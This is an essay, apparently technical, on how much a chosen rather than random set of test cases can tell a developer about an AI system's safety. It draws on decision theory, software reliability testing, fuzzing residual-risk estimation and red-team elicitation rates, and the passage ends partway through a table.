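# The value of AI evaluation results when the test cases were not drawn at random

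## How the value of a test result is calculated

An evaluator runs an AI system on a set of inputs and judges the outputs by some rule. The inputs may be exam questions, requests for dangerous help or whole conversations. Evaluators rarely draw them at random from what real users type. Red-teamers search for requests that make the system misbehave. Benchmark designers remove questions that every existing model answers correctly. Some test suites use an algorithm to pick the most informative next item. Developers also decide which results to publish after seeing them.

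Most statistical methods that people apply to AI evaluation results assume that the test cases are a random sample. When the cases were chosen instead, the estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. A system can look far worse than it is because the testers only tried hard cases, or far safer because they missed the inputs on which it fails. Chosen cases are still informative, sometimes more so per case than random ones. To calculate how informative they are, we need to know what decision the result should inform and how the cases were selected.

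The decision that a test result informs is usually whether to release the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence for oversight.

### Value of information

The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from seeing a result before deciding. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces its formal study back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Dennis Lindley then measured experiments by the Shannon information they yield, and Morris DeGroot extended the measure to arbitrary loss functions.

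The calculation needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world with a probability for each, and a loss for every pairing of action and state. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) frames the choice between launching a new policy and rolling it back in much the same terms. With *a* for the action, *S* for the true state, *R* for the test result and *L* for the loss, the formula is:

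Value of information = min_a E[L(a, S)] − E_R[ min_a E[L(a, S) | R] ]

The first term is the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve using prior beliefs alone. For the second term, the decision-maker updates those beliefs on each possible result and finds the expected loss of the best action under the updated beliefs. The second term is the average of these losses, weighted by the probability of each result.

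*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the same quantity in terms of utility, for an ideal agent who knows the joint distribution of results and states. The figure is therefore an upper bound. Nobody who sees only the same result can do better on average, and many people will do worse.

### A release decision with a random test

Suppose a developer has a chatbot that is either acceptable or unsafe, and puts the probability that it is unsafe at 0.2. Releasing an unsafe chatbot causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and delaying an acceptable one causes a loss of 10. The other two outcomes cause no loss. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for releasing and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for delaying, so the developer delays.

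Suppose the developer now tests the system on 300 conversations drawn at random from the kind it will have in real use. An unsafe system fails in 1% of such conversations and an acceptable one in 0.1%. The probability of a clean result, meaning no failures, is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 if the system is unsafe and 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.741 if it is acceptable.

| | Clean result | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|
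| Probability if unsafe | 0.049 | 0.951 |
| Probability if acceptable | 0.741 | 0.259 |
| Overall probability | 0.602 | 0.398 |
| Probability of "unsafe" afterwards | 1.6% | 47.8% |
| Expected loss of releasing | 1.6 | 47.8 |
| Expected loss of delaying | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Best action | release | delay |

So the developer releases after a clean result and delays otherwise. An unsafe system may still pass by chance, which adds 0.2 × 0.049 × 100 ≈ 0.98 to the expected loss. An acceptable system may show a failure and be delayed unnecessarily, which adds 0.8 × 0.259 × 10 ≈ 2.07. The total is about 3.05, so the test is worth about 8 − 3.05 = 4.95. A test that always revealed the true state would be worth 8.

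Kaur derives a general rule that a system should be released when the odds of "unsafe" against "acceptable" are no higher than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from an unsafe release. Here that threshold is 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. The prior odds are 1 to 4, so a result changes the decision only if it cuts them by a factor of at least 2.5. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio (how much more probable the result is if the system is unsafe than if it is acceptable). For 300 clean conversations the ratio is 0.049 / 0.741 ≈ 0.066, which cuts the odds about fifteenfold, more than enough to justify release.

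For 100 clean conversations the ratio is about 0.405, just above the 0.4 the developer needs. The best action is then to delay whatever the test finds, so the value of the test is exactly zero. It first becomes positive at 102 conversations. The 100 clean conversations are still some evidence of safety, but the value of evidence depends on the loss function. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a case where the loss is a logarithmic penalty on stated probabilities. The value of a signal then equals the mutual information between signal and state, so any evidence has some value. The developer, however, is choosing between two actions with a threshold between them, and evidence that leaves the developer on the same side of the threshold has no value.

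A single failure in the 300 tests lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 14%. An acceptable system produces exactly one failure about 22% of the time, while an unsafe one does so only about 15% of the time because it usually produces several. A 14% probability is still too high for release, so in this example the developer only needs to know whether there were any failures.

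### When looking at a result can hurt

Seeing a test result cannot raise the expected loss of a decision-maker who knows how the result came about. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) contains a short proof. After any result, the action that is best on the updated beliefs is at least as good, by those beliefs, as the action that was best beforehand. The updated probabilities average back to the prior over all results (in the example, 0.602 × 1.6% + 0.398 × 47.8% ≈ 20%), so the old action has the same expected loss as before. Responding to the result therefore does at least as well on average as keeping the old action.

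I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists its conditions. The condition that matters most for release decisions is that the choice of action must not change the probabilities of the states. A developer would arguably break this condition if its habit of releasing after clean results led its engineers to train the system for clean results.

The decision-maker also has to be able to ignore the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for decision-makers who must act on it, if they hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A company rule under which a clean test triggers release removes the option to ignore the result.

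Misreading is probably the more common problem. Xu gives a numerical example from driving. A driver is thinking of moving one lane to the left, next to a truck that may be hiding another car. The hidden car cuts in 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes. Suppose the driver sees the truck brake, takes it as an opening, and changes lanes, still assuming the risk is 15%. This way of driving has an expected loss of 0.02. A driver who had seen nothing would have stayed in the same lane, with an expected loss of 0. The observation therefore has a value of −0.02, even though it was accurate, because the driver did not account for the connection between the truck's braking and the hidden car.

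The release decision can go wrong in the same way, with much worse consequences. Suppose every failure happens in one kind of conversation, which makes up 1% of real use. An unsafe system fails in all of these conversations and an acceptable one fails in a tenth of them, so the failure rates in use are 1% and 0.1%, as before. But whoever chose the 300 test conversations mostly left this kind out, so each test conversation has only a 0.01% chance of being of this kind. A clean result now has probability 0.970 if the system is unsafe and 0.997 if it is acceptable.

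A developer who knows how the conversations were chosen learns almost nothing from a clean result and delays anyway, so the test has a value of zero. A developer who assumes the conversations are a random sample uses 0.049 and 0.741, concludes that the probability of "unsafe" is 1.6%, and releases. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.970 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.003 × 10 ≈ 19.4. The value of the test to this developer is 8 − 19.4 = −11.4, which is nearly as bad as releasing with no test.

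*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the general inequality for a simpler error, in which the decision-maker has the wrong reading. For example, someone who believes the temperature is 18°C when it is 21°C will on average choose no better than someone who has it right. In the release case, the reading of no failures is correct, but the decision-maker has the wrong model of how it was produced.

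### What random sampling supplied, and what has to replace it

In the original example random sampling entered in one place. It supplied the numbers 0.049 and 0.741.

The deployment distribution is how often each input reaches the system in real use, and the test distribution is how often each input appears in the evaluation. Software engineers call the deployment distribution the operational profile. Zhao (2026) stresses in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that it varies with the user: two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one of them more often enters the inputs that trigger a fault. A failure rate is always a share of inputs under one of these two distributions. Random sampling from real use makes the distributions the same, so the 1% and 0.1% that describe deployment also describe each test conversation.

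Raising 0.99 to the power of 300 also assumes that the conversations are independent. Kaur points out that real benchmarks often contain families of prompts built from a common template, and applies the standard correction of dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 conversations provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation, but there is no doubt that clustering makes clean results more probable at any given failure rate.

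When someone has chosen the test cases, only the two probabilities change, while the prior, the losses, Bayes' rule and the choice of the action with the lowest expected loss stay the same. The probabilities now have to be calculated from the selection rule, meaning the procedure (known or unknown) that determined which cases or results the decision-maker sees. Selection can enter at four points.

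**Inputs.** The evaluator may favour some kinds of input over others, as in the example of the missing conversations. Favouring hard inputs is a good idea for some purposes. According to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, the choice between typical inputs and deliberate probing for failures depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a red team finds no failures, the release calculation has to combine that result with the team's elicitation rates, meaning how often its procedure gets a failure out of an unsafe system and how often out of an acceptable one.

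An evaluator may repeat the same test many times and count the system as failing if it fails even once. If a system fails in 1% of independent tries, the evaluator could correctly report a failure rate of 1% per try or about 63% per set of 100 tries.

A designer may choose test questions by past outcomes, keeping only those that an earlier model got wrong. The selection then depends on that model's mistakes, including those made by bad luck, and a new model's score depends partly on whether it makes similar mistakes.

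Someone may run several tests and publish only the ones that look good. If a developer can run the 300-conversation test ten times on fresh samples and publish any clean run, the chance that an unsafe system produces at least one clean run rises from 0.049 to about 0.40.

One evaluation can involve several of these, in which case the two probabilities have to reflect all of them together.

### From a clean test to a limit on the deployment failure rate

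People often want something simpler than a full decision analysis, such as an upper limit on the failure rate in use. A clean result on the test distribution can't establish one, however many cases the test contains. To argue this, Kaur supposes that a system fails on every input of one kind and on no others. These inputs can be an arbitrarily small share of the test while making up nearly all of deployment. The test then comes out clean, even though the system fails nearly every time anyone uses it.

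Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a more everyday example, in which testers try out a self-driving car on data with little snow and the buyer lives somewhere snowy. Srivastava also derives a minimum size for the error. Suppose the troublesome kind of input makes up a share ε of the test distribution and a share δ of deployment, and let *G* be the gap in average loss between these inputs and all others. After *m* random draws from the test distribution, any method of estimating the deployment loss has an average error of at least (δG/4)(1 − ε)^m on the worst system in the class. The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that none of the draws is of the troublesome kind, in which case a safe system and an unsafe one produce the same data.

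This worst-case theorem concerns systems that behave exactly like safe ones except on the troublesome kind of input, and it does not predict how typical chatbots behave. It does show that clever analysis cannot make up for a test that never included the relevant inputs. Srivastava's more practical result is that a test needs about 3/ε draws to have a 95% chance of including the troublesome kind at least once. In the example above, where ε was 0.01%, that means about 30,000 conversations instead of 300.

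Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar asymmetry. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) estimates how dangerous a system is by the highest level of danger that any test has demonstrated, and describes this estimate as a lower bound. Failing to demonstrate a capability therefore does not limit how dangerous the system could be.

To calculate an upper limit on the deployment failure rate, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions. The simplest is that no kind of input is more than *w* times as common in deployment as in the test. Then the deployment failure rate is at most *w* times the test failure rate.

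The deployment failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all kinds of input x, where p(x) is the share of kind x in deployment and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. If q(x) is the share of kind x in the test, this sum equals the sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x). *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this identity in its general form, with the ratio p(x)/q(x) as a weight on each test case (called the importance weight in later sections). If the ratio never exceeds *w*, replacing it with *w* everywhere cannot make the sum smaller. The new sum is *w* times the test failure rate, so the deployment failure rate is at most that high.

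The condition is also necessary for the bound to hold for every possible system, as *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) proves for general losses. If some kind of input is more than *w* times as common in deployment as in the test, a system that fails only on that kind violates the bound. The argument also assumes that f(x) is the same in both settings, so each kind of input must be defined narrowly enough for this to be true. For example, if "medical questions" are equally common in the test and in deployment, the ratio for the category is 1, but if the test has the easy ones, the ratio for hard medical questions is much larger.

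The 300 clean conversations give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the failure rate under the test distribution. If *w* is 1, the limit for deployment is also about 1%, and if *w* is 5, it is about 5%. In the example with the missing conversations, *w* was at least 100, so the results set no limit below 100%.

A much smaller mismatch is enough to make the test useless for the release decision. If the failure-prone conversations are only three times as common in deployment as in the test, a clean result has probability 0.367 for an unsafe system and 0.905 for an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is 0.406, slightly above the 0.4 that the developer needs, so the test loses its entire value of 4.95.

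Engineers of nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down in an emergency, faced this problem well before anyone tested chatbots. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, start from the industrial standard IEC 61508, whose usual calculation assumes that tests follow the same distribution as real demands on the system. They find that when the distributions differ, the confidence limit grows by the factor *w*, the largest ratio of operational share to test share.

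In their worked example a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, and the 95% limit on its failure probability is about 0.001. The rarest class received only 6 of the tests, a share of 0.2%. If its true share in operation is 10 percentage points higher, the ratio is 0.102 / 0.002 = 51, and the limit rises to about 0.051. The 3,000 tests are then worth about as much as 59 well-matched ones. (The bound is somewhat pessimistic here. An exact numerical solution gives 0.040.)

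The remedy requires comparatively few extra tests. Adding 300 tests on the rare class alone, a 10% increase in the total, holds the worst case to about 2.3 times the original limit. The worst case still exceeds that limit because the 10 points of uncertainty could fall on another class. Adding 300 tests to every class restores the original limit but makes the test 50% larger. The evaluator can therefore reduce *w* by testing rare kinds of input more often than their expected frequency, as long as the common kinds still get as many tests as before.

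Estimates of *w* are shaky for chatbots, which have no equivalent of a reactor's list of demand classes and their rough frequencies. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This suggests large ratios but does not measure *w*, and it covers only ordinary traffic. The same benchmarks could be much closer to what attackers send. The deployment distribution also changes, so a value of *w* that held on the day of release may not hold a year later. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that natural differences between the prompts a model was tuned on and the prompts users send are associated with worse performance after deployment.

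## Software testing: looking for faults or imitating use

In the 1990s software engineers disagreed about whether testers should hunt for failures or imitate ordinary use. Most testers hunted. They tried inputs that seemed likely to make a program fail, such as values at the edge of the permitted range, or they tried to exercise every part of the code. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, call this debug testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs with the frequencies expected in real use and waits for failures to turn up. Only a small minority of companies worked this way. (AI developers who replay real user conversations through a new model are doing much the same thing.)

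The Cleanroom development method generally left out debug testing. Its supporters argued that careful mathematical design prevents most faults, and that operational testing then finds the rest with probabilities that match their seriousness. One critic, Beizer, wrote that the method led to false confidence. Case studies didn't settle the dispute, partly because nobody could afford to run the same large project twice with different testing methods.

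Earlier theoretical comparisons scored a testing method by its chance of triggering at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead scored it by delivered reliability, which is how rarely the program fails in use after testers repair everything they found.

### A model of testing and repair

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998) gives the fullest account of the model. A program has several faults, each of which is a set of inputs that fail now but would all work after a single repair. One random use of the program triggers fault *i* with probability qᵢ, and one debug test triggers it with probability dᵢ. An operational test simulates a random use, so it also triggers the fault with probability qᵢ.

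The testers notice every failure, and each repair removes exactly one fault without adding new ones. A fault therefore survives *T* independent debug tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)^T, and if it survives it adds qᵢ to the failure rate in use. The expected failure rate after testing and repair is:

Debug testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

Operational testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

In a hypothetical example, a program has two faults and a budget of 100 tests. Users trigger the common fault once in 100 uses and the rare fault once in 100,000, so before testing the program fails in about 1% of uses. Each test by the debug tester has a 0.3 probability of finding the rare fault but only a 0.001 probability of finding the common one.

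| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the common fault | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| Chance of finding the rare fault | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of faults found | 1.095 | 0.635 |
| Expected failure rate after repair | 0.905% | 0.367% |

The debug tester finds more faults and is almost certain to find at least one, but delivers a program that fails about two and a half times as often as the one delivered by the tester who imitates use. Nearly all the debug tester's success comes from a fault that hardly any user would have encountered.

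This comparison treats every failure as equally harmful. Frankl and colleagues make the same simplification, but say that one could apply their results separately to each level of severity. In the example, debug testing is better if a failure from the rare fault does more than about 540 times as much harm as one from the common fault. A ratio that large is easy to imagine if the common failure is a wrong date and the rare one is a fatal overdose.

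### When each method delivers the better program

If the program has only one fault, debug testing does better whenever *d* is larger than *q*. If debug tests cost more, so that the budget covers either T_D debug tests or T_R operational ones, then for small *d* and *q* debug testing does better when *d* × T_D > *q* × T_R. With several faults, debug testing is certain to do better if it is better at finding each of them. Frankl and colleagues suspect that debug testers usually have this case in mind, and call it a very strong assumption.

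Operational testing does better than debug testing if all the faults are equally common in use and the two methods have the same total probability of finding a fault per test, because the debug tester can then only do worse by favouring some faults over others. Its advantage is much larger in what Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", where the debug tester keeps finding faults that have almost no effect on users while missing one that does affect them. The two-fault program above is a small example.

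The ranking can also change with the number of tests. In one of their examples, a program has one fault that users trigger once in 1,000 uses and 19 faults that are each triggered once in 10,000. The debug tester divides the tests equally among 20 groups of inputs, each containing one fault, and is good at finding only the most common fault. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with testing that imitates use. The rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests they are 0.0019 and 0.0007, because the debug tester has still found almost none of the 19 rarer faults.

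For programs that already fail extremely rarely, operational tests will almost never trigger a failure, so only debug testing has much chance of improving them further. Whether it does depends on whether the tester's hunches match the actual faults.

The comparison so far has been between averages, but a buyer may care more about whether the program meets a target. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one large fault, triggered in 1% of uses, and five small ones, each triggered in 0.1%. To get the failure rate down to 1%, the testers must find either the large fault or all five small ones. With six tests, a debug tester who has a 50% chance of finding each small fault finds at least one fault 97% of the time, while an operational tester does so only 9% of the time. But the operational tester meets the target more often, 5.8% of the time compared with 4.1%. The debug tester usually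 finds only some of the small faults, which isn't enough to meet the target, and makes only one attempt at the large one.

Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, add that testers don't know which faults a program has. They imagine a population of similar programs, each with its own random selection from a list of possible faults. Their first example has ten possible large faults, each present in 10% of programs and triggered in 0.2% of uses, and twenty possible small faults, each present in 90% of programs and triggered in 0.002% of uses. The debug tester is equally good at finding all thirty.

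After 16,384 tests, both methods have reduced the average failure rate from 0.236% to about 0.026%, but about 10% of the debug-tested programs still have a large fault, compared with practically none of the operationally tested ones. After twice as many tests, debug testing has a much lower average failure rate (0.003% against 0.019%), but 1.2% of its programs still have a large fault.

Whether this spread matters depends on the loss function. If the loss is proportional to the number of failures in use, the decision-maker needs only the average failure rate. If the loss jumps when the failure rate passes some limit, as it might for a regulator, the method with the worse average can be the better choice. Pizza and Strigini call their conclusions conjectures from a few examples, and they assume equal skill at finding every fault for convenience, without considering it typical. But they find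 the same pattern with an idealised debug tester who knows where every possible fault would be and lacks only the time to check them all.

### Repair and assessment

A test can be valuable because it leads to a repair, or because it tells the decision-maker how good the program now is. In the two-fault example, the repair value of 100 tests is the fall in the expected failure rate, about 0.10 percentage points for debug testing and 0.63 for operational testing. Debug testing would have the higher repair value if the tester's chance of finding the common fault were 0.05 per test instead of 0.001, because it would then leave a failure rate of only about 0.006%.

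The assessment value of testing depends on what someone can infer from the results. Suppose a program has the common fault with probability 0.2, and the losses are the same as in the chatbot release decision. To justify release, a result must then cut the odds of the fault by a factor of at least 2.5. The testers run 100 tests and never trigger the fault.

If these were operational tests, the result has probability 0.366 with the fault present and 1 with it absent, so the odds of a fault fall by a factor of 2.7, just enough for release. If they were debug tests by the weaker tester, the probability with the fault present is 0.905, and the odds fall by a factor of only about 1.1. If they were debug tests by the better tester, that probability is 0.006, and the odds fall by a factor of about 170.

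The two debug testers could hand in identical reports. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know each tester's chance of finding the common fault, and nobody can work that out from tests that never found it. The operational tester avoids this problem because each test is exactly as likely to trigger the fault as a real use is. The tests are therefore likely to find a fault that matters to users, even if nobody knows what it is.

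Debug testing can therefore be very good for repair and still provide little evidence about the resulting program. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability, even if it achieves it. They also advise against relying on debug testers' opinions of their own skill, and recommend that large organisations spend a little on measuring how their test inputs perform compared with operational ones. Such measurements would at least give the reader of a clean debug report some basis for choosing between 0.001 and 0.05.

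Repairs also make a program's reliability harder to assess. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that nobody can be sure an individual repair has made a program more reliable. For software with very strict requirements, they say, testing therefore starts again after each repair, and only a series of tests that begins after the last change and finds no faults can justify release. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million operational tests without a failure. A developer might sensibly use debug testing first, while there is still plenty to repair, and then operational testing on the final version. This is not enough for the strictest requirements, because the operational testing would take too long.

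Bertolino and Strigini also examine a proposal to make programs more "testable", meaning more likely to fail a test if they contain a fault. Passing the tests is then better evidence that the program has no faults. But if a fault remains, the program may also fail more often in use. They find that if a program is too complex to be free of faults, making it more testable can make it less trustworthy, even after it passes its tests. One way to avoid this is to check the program's internal state as well as its output. The tester can then catch errors that would not have affected the output, which makes faults easier to find without causing more failures for users.

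### Searches that learn from what they find

Frankl and colleagues assume that each test is independent of earlier tests. Many modern testing tools are designed to break this assumption. Fuzzing tools, or fuzzers, automatically generate enormous numbers of inputs, run the program on them and check for crashes. A blackbox fuzzer makes new inputs by randomly altering a fixed set of starting inputs. A greybox fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the starting set and makes later inputs from it.

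An engineer whose fuzzer has found no bugs needs to decide when to stop. That decision depends on the residual risk, the probability that the next generated input triggers a bug. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this like an ecologist's problem of estimating how many species a survey has missed. The engineer estimates the probability that the next input does anything new, such as reaching new code. Triggering an undiscovered bug would also be new, so this probability is an upper limit on the residual risk.

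The usual estimate of the chance that a fuzzer's next input will reach new code, called Good-Turing, is the number of code elements reached exactly once divided by the number of inputs. For example, 500 such elements in 50 million inputs would give an estimate of 10 in a million. The reasoning is easiest to see if each input reaches only one element. An input that was the only one to reach its element would have reached new code had it come last. The share of such inputs therefore estimates the chance that the next input will reach new code, as long as it comes from the same distribution as the others.

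A blackbox fuzzer roughly meets this condition, but a greybox fuzzer does not. A greybox fuzzer keeps improving the set of inputs it starts from, so its chance of triggering any particular bug rises during the campaign. An estimate of the remaining risk that treats the early inputs as typical is too low, because those inputs came from a less effective search. Researchers call this adaptive bias. A red team that builds each new prompt on earlier prompts that worked would have the same problem if it estimated the remaining risk this way.

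Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the first probabilistic analysis of adaptive bias. They find that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk falls to the permitted level, the campaign might need to be orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that level. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, describes how the group checked this by modifying LibFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer, to calculate the true discovery probability during a campaign, and comparing it with the estimates.

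The bias shrinks as a campaign goes on, because the fuzzer finds new code less often and its starting set changes less. This is of limited help to an engineer who wants to know whether it is safe to stop early. Liyanage reports a possible remedy, which relies on the discovery probability falling roughly as a power of the number of inputs. For most of the programs studied, a line fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained more than 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the discovery probability. Even with a fit this good on a logarithmic scale, the estimated probability can be several times too high or too low at the point where the engineer wants to stop.

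*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing bias corrections from ecology, where researchers adjust their estimates when they have searched more intensively around each find. Fuzzing has the advantage that the engineer can measure the bias while the campaign is running, by comparing each prediction with what the fuzzer finds next.

The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high for an unrelated reason. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), which mainly studies campaigns with a fixed input distribution, points out that one input can reach a long stretch of new code, and the usual estimate counts every element of it as a separate discovery. In the paper's illustration, the hundredth input raises the number of elements reached exactly once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated "probability" of a discovery becomes 1,021 out of 100, or 10.21. Lee and Böhme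 instead count the inputs that reached at least one such element, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03.

On eight real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of Good-Turing's. An engineer using Good-Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much testing time as one using the new estimator. The new estimator's error was also smaller in greybox campaigns, by up to a factor of ten, although its theory assumes a fixed distribution. Adaptive bias remains an open problem. In a 2026 study plan, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues propose to test a recent hypothesis that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of elements the fuzzer has reached exactly once equals the number it has reached exactly twice.

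Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply to the fuzzer's next input rather than a user's. An engineer can use it to judge whether more fuzzing is likely to be worthwhile. To estimate the failure rate in use, the engineer would also need to know how common the failing inputs are among users' inputs compared with the fuzzer's.

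## What a red team shows when it finds a failure or finds none

A red team tests an AI system roughly as debug testers test a program, and reports either the failures it found or that it found none. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, correctly concluded after a 2024 workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. A developer can decide on a release without that guarantee if it knows how far each result should shift the probability that the system is unsafe.

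Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, calculates this in a preprint, first for fixed lists of prompts and then for red teams that search. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and most of the difficulty is in finding the right numbers to use.

### How far a clean benchmark shifts belief

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent prompts. An unsafe system fails on each with probability *p*, and an acceptable one with probability *rp*, where *r* is between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then:

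Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

The approximation holds when *p* is small. On average, an unsafe system fails *np* times and an acceptable one fails *rnp* times, a difference of *np*(1 − *r*). Finding no failures is therefore strong evidence only if we would expect the unsafe system to fail at least a few more times than the acceptable one.

To cut the odds of "unsafe" to a fraction τ of what they were, the evaluator needs:

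n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

In the release decision, τ is 0.4, *p* is 1% and *r* is 0.1. The formula gives 101.25, which is why the random test first became valuable at 102 conversations. If the acceptable system failed half as often as the unsafe one, instead of a tenth as often, the developer would need 182 conversations.

Kaur mostly uses this twofold difference because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. Cutting the odds tenfold then takes 458 clean prompts if an unsafe system fails 1% of the time, 4,602 if it fails 0.1% of the time, and 46,049 if it fails 0.01% of the time. AdvBench has 520 prompts and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100, so the existing suites are big enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones.

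Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a given testing budget. For example, if an evaluator can run 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe when the unsafe system's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Summarising or reweighting the same results cannot raise the ceiling. A stricter judge can raise it, because counting borderline outputs as failures increases *p*, but the evaluator is then testing for a milder kind of failure.

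Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than showing that one model's rate is low. Suppose an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one fails half as often. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

### When one failure counts for more than none

If the system fails exactly once in *n* prompts, the likelihood ratio is:

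Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

The factor 1/r is the evidence from the failure, because an unsafe system is 1/r times as likely as a safe one to fail on any given prompt. The rest is the evidence from the *n* − 1 prompts on which the system behaved well, which favors the conclusion that it is safe.

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit changes the odds by a factor of two. With 520 prompts and a twofold difference in failure rates, the results are:

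| Failure rate if unsafe | Clean result | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards acceptable | 2.77 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards acceptable | 0.88 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards acceptable | 0.63 bits towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards unsafe |

At a 1% failure rate a clean result cuts the odds nearly fourteenfold, and at 0.01% it cuts them by less than 3%.

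The two results are equally strong at what Kaur calls the crossing rate. On a natural logarithmic scale, a clean result shifts the odds by np(1 − r) towards "acceptable", and a single failure shifts them by about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r) towards "unsafe". Setting these equal gives:

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

The crossing rate is about 0.13% for 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5. Kaur concludes that above this rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure.

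In the top two rows of the table, both results favour "acceptable", so "outweighs" is a slightly odd word there. At about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure is no evidence either way. Above that rate, a single failure favours "acceptable", because an unsafe system would usually have failed more often. (This is also why one failure in 300 conversations lowered the probability of "unsafe" in the release example.) It is only between 0.13% and 0.27% that a clean result outweighs a single failure favouring "unsafe".

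The evidential ceiling is also a poor guide to what a test is worth, because it describes only the best result an evaluator could get, while the value of information averages over all possible results. If the developer in the release example used 520 independent prompts, with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would be strong evidence, but even the acceptable system would produce one only 7% of the time. The developer's best policy would be to release after two failures or fewer, and the test would be worth about 2.0. The 300 random conversations were worth more, 4.95, because the two systems' failure rates differed tenfold.

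### Elicitation rates

Red teams usually adjust their tests in response to what the system does, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur extends the calculation to them by replacing the failure rates with elicitation rates, the probabilities that the team's whole procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system (*q₁*) or an acceptable one (*q₀*). Finding no failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and finding one multiplies them by q₁/q₀.

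Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, applies the concept of discrimination to attacks, as educational testers have long done with exam questions. An attack is most informative if robust models resist it and other models don't, so what matters is the gap between its success rates on the two groups. An attack that works on every model has a perfect success rate but doesn't help the evaluator distinguish robust models from the rest.

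In the release decision, the developer delays by default and releases only if a clean result is convincing enough. One red-team campaign is therefore worth 8(1 − q₀) − 20(1 − q₁), or zero if that is negative. The first term is the saving from releasing acceptable systems that pass, and the second is the expected loss from releasing unsafe ones that pass.

| Elicitation rates (unsafe, acceptable) | "Unsafe" after a failure | "Unsafe" after a clean result | Value |
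|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 69% | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| 0.9, 0.85 | 21% | 14% | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.001 | 99% | 15% | 0 |

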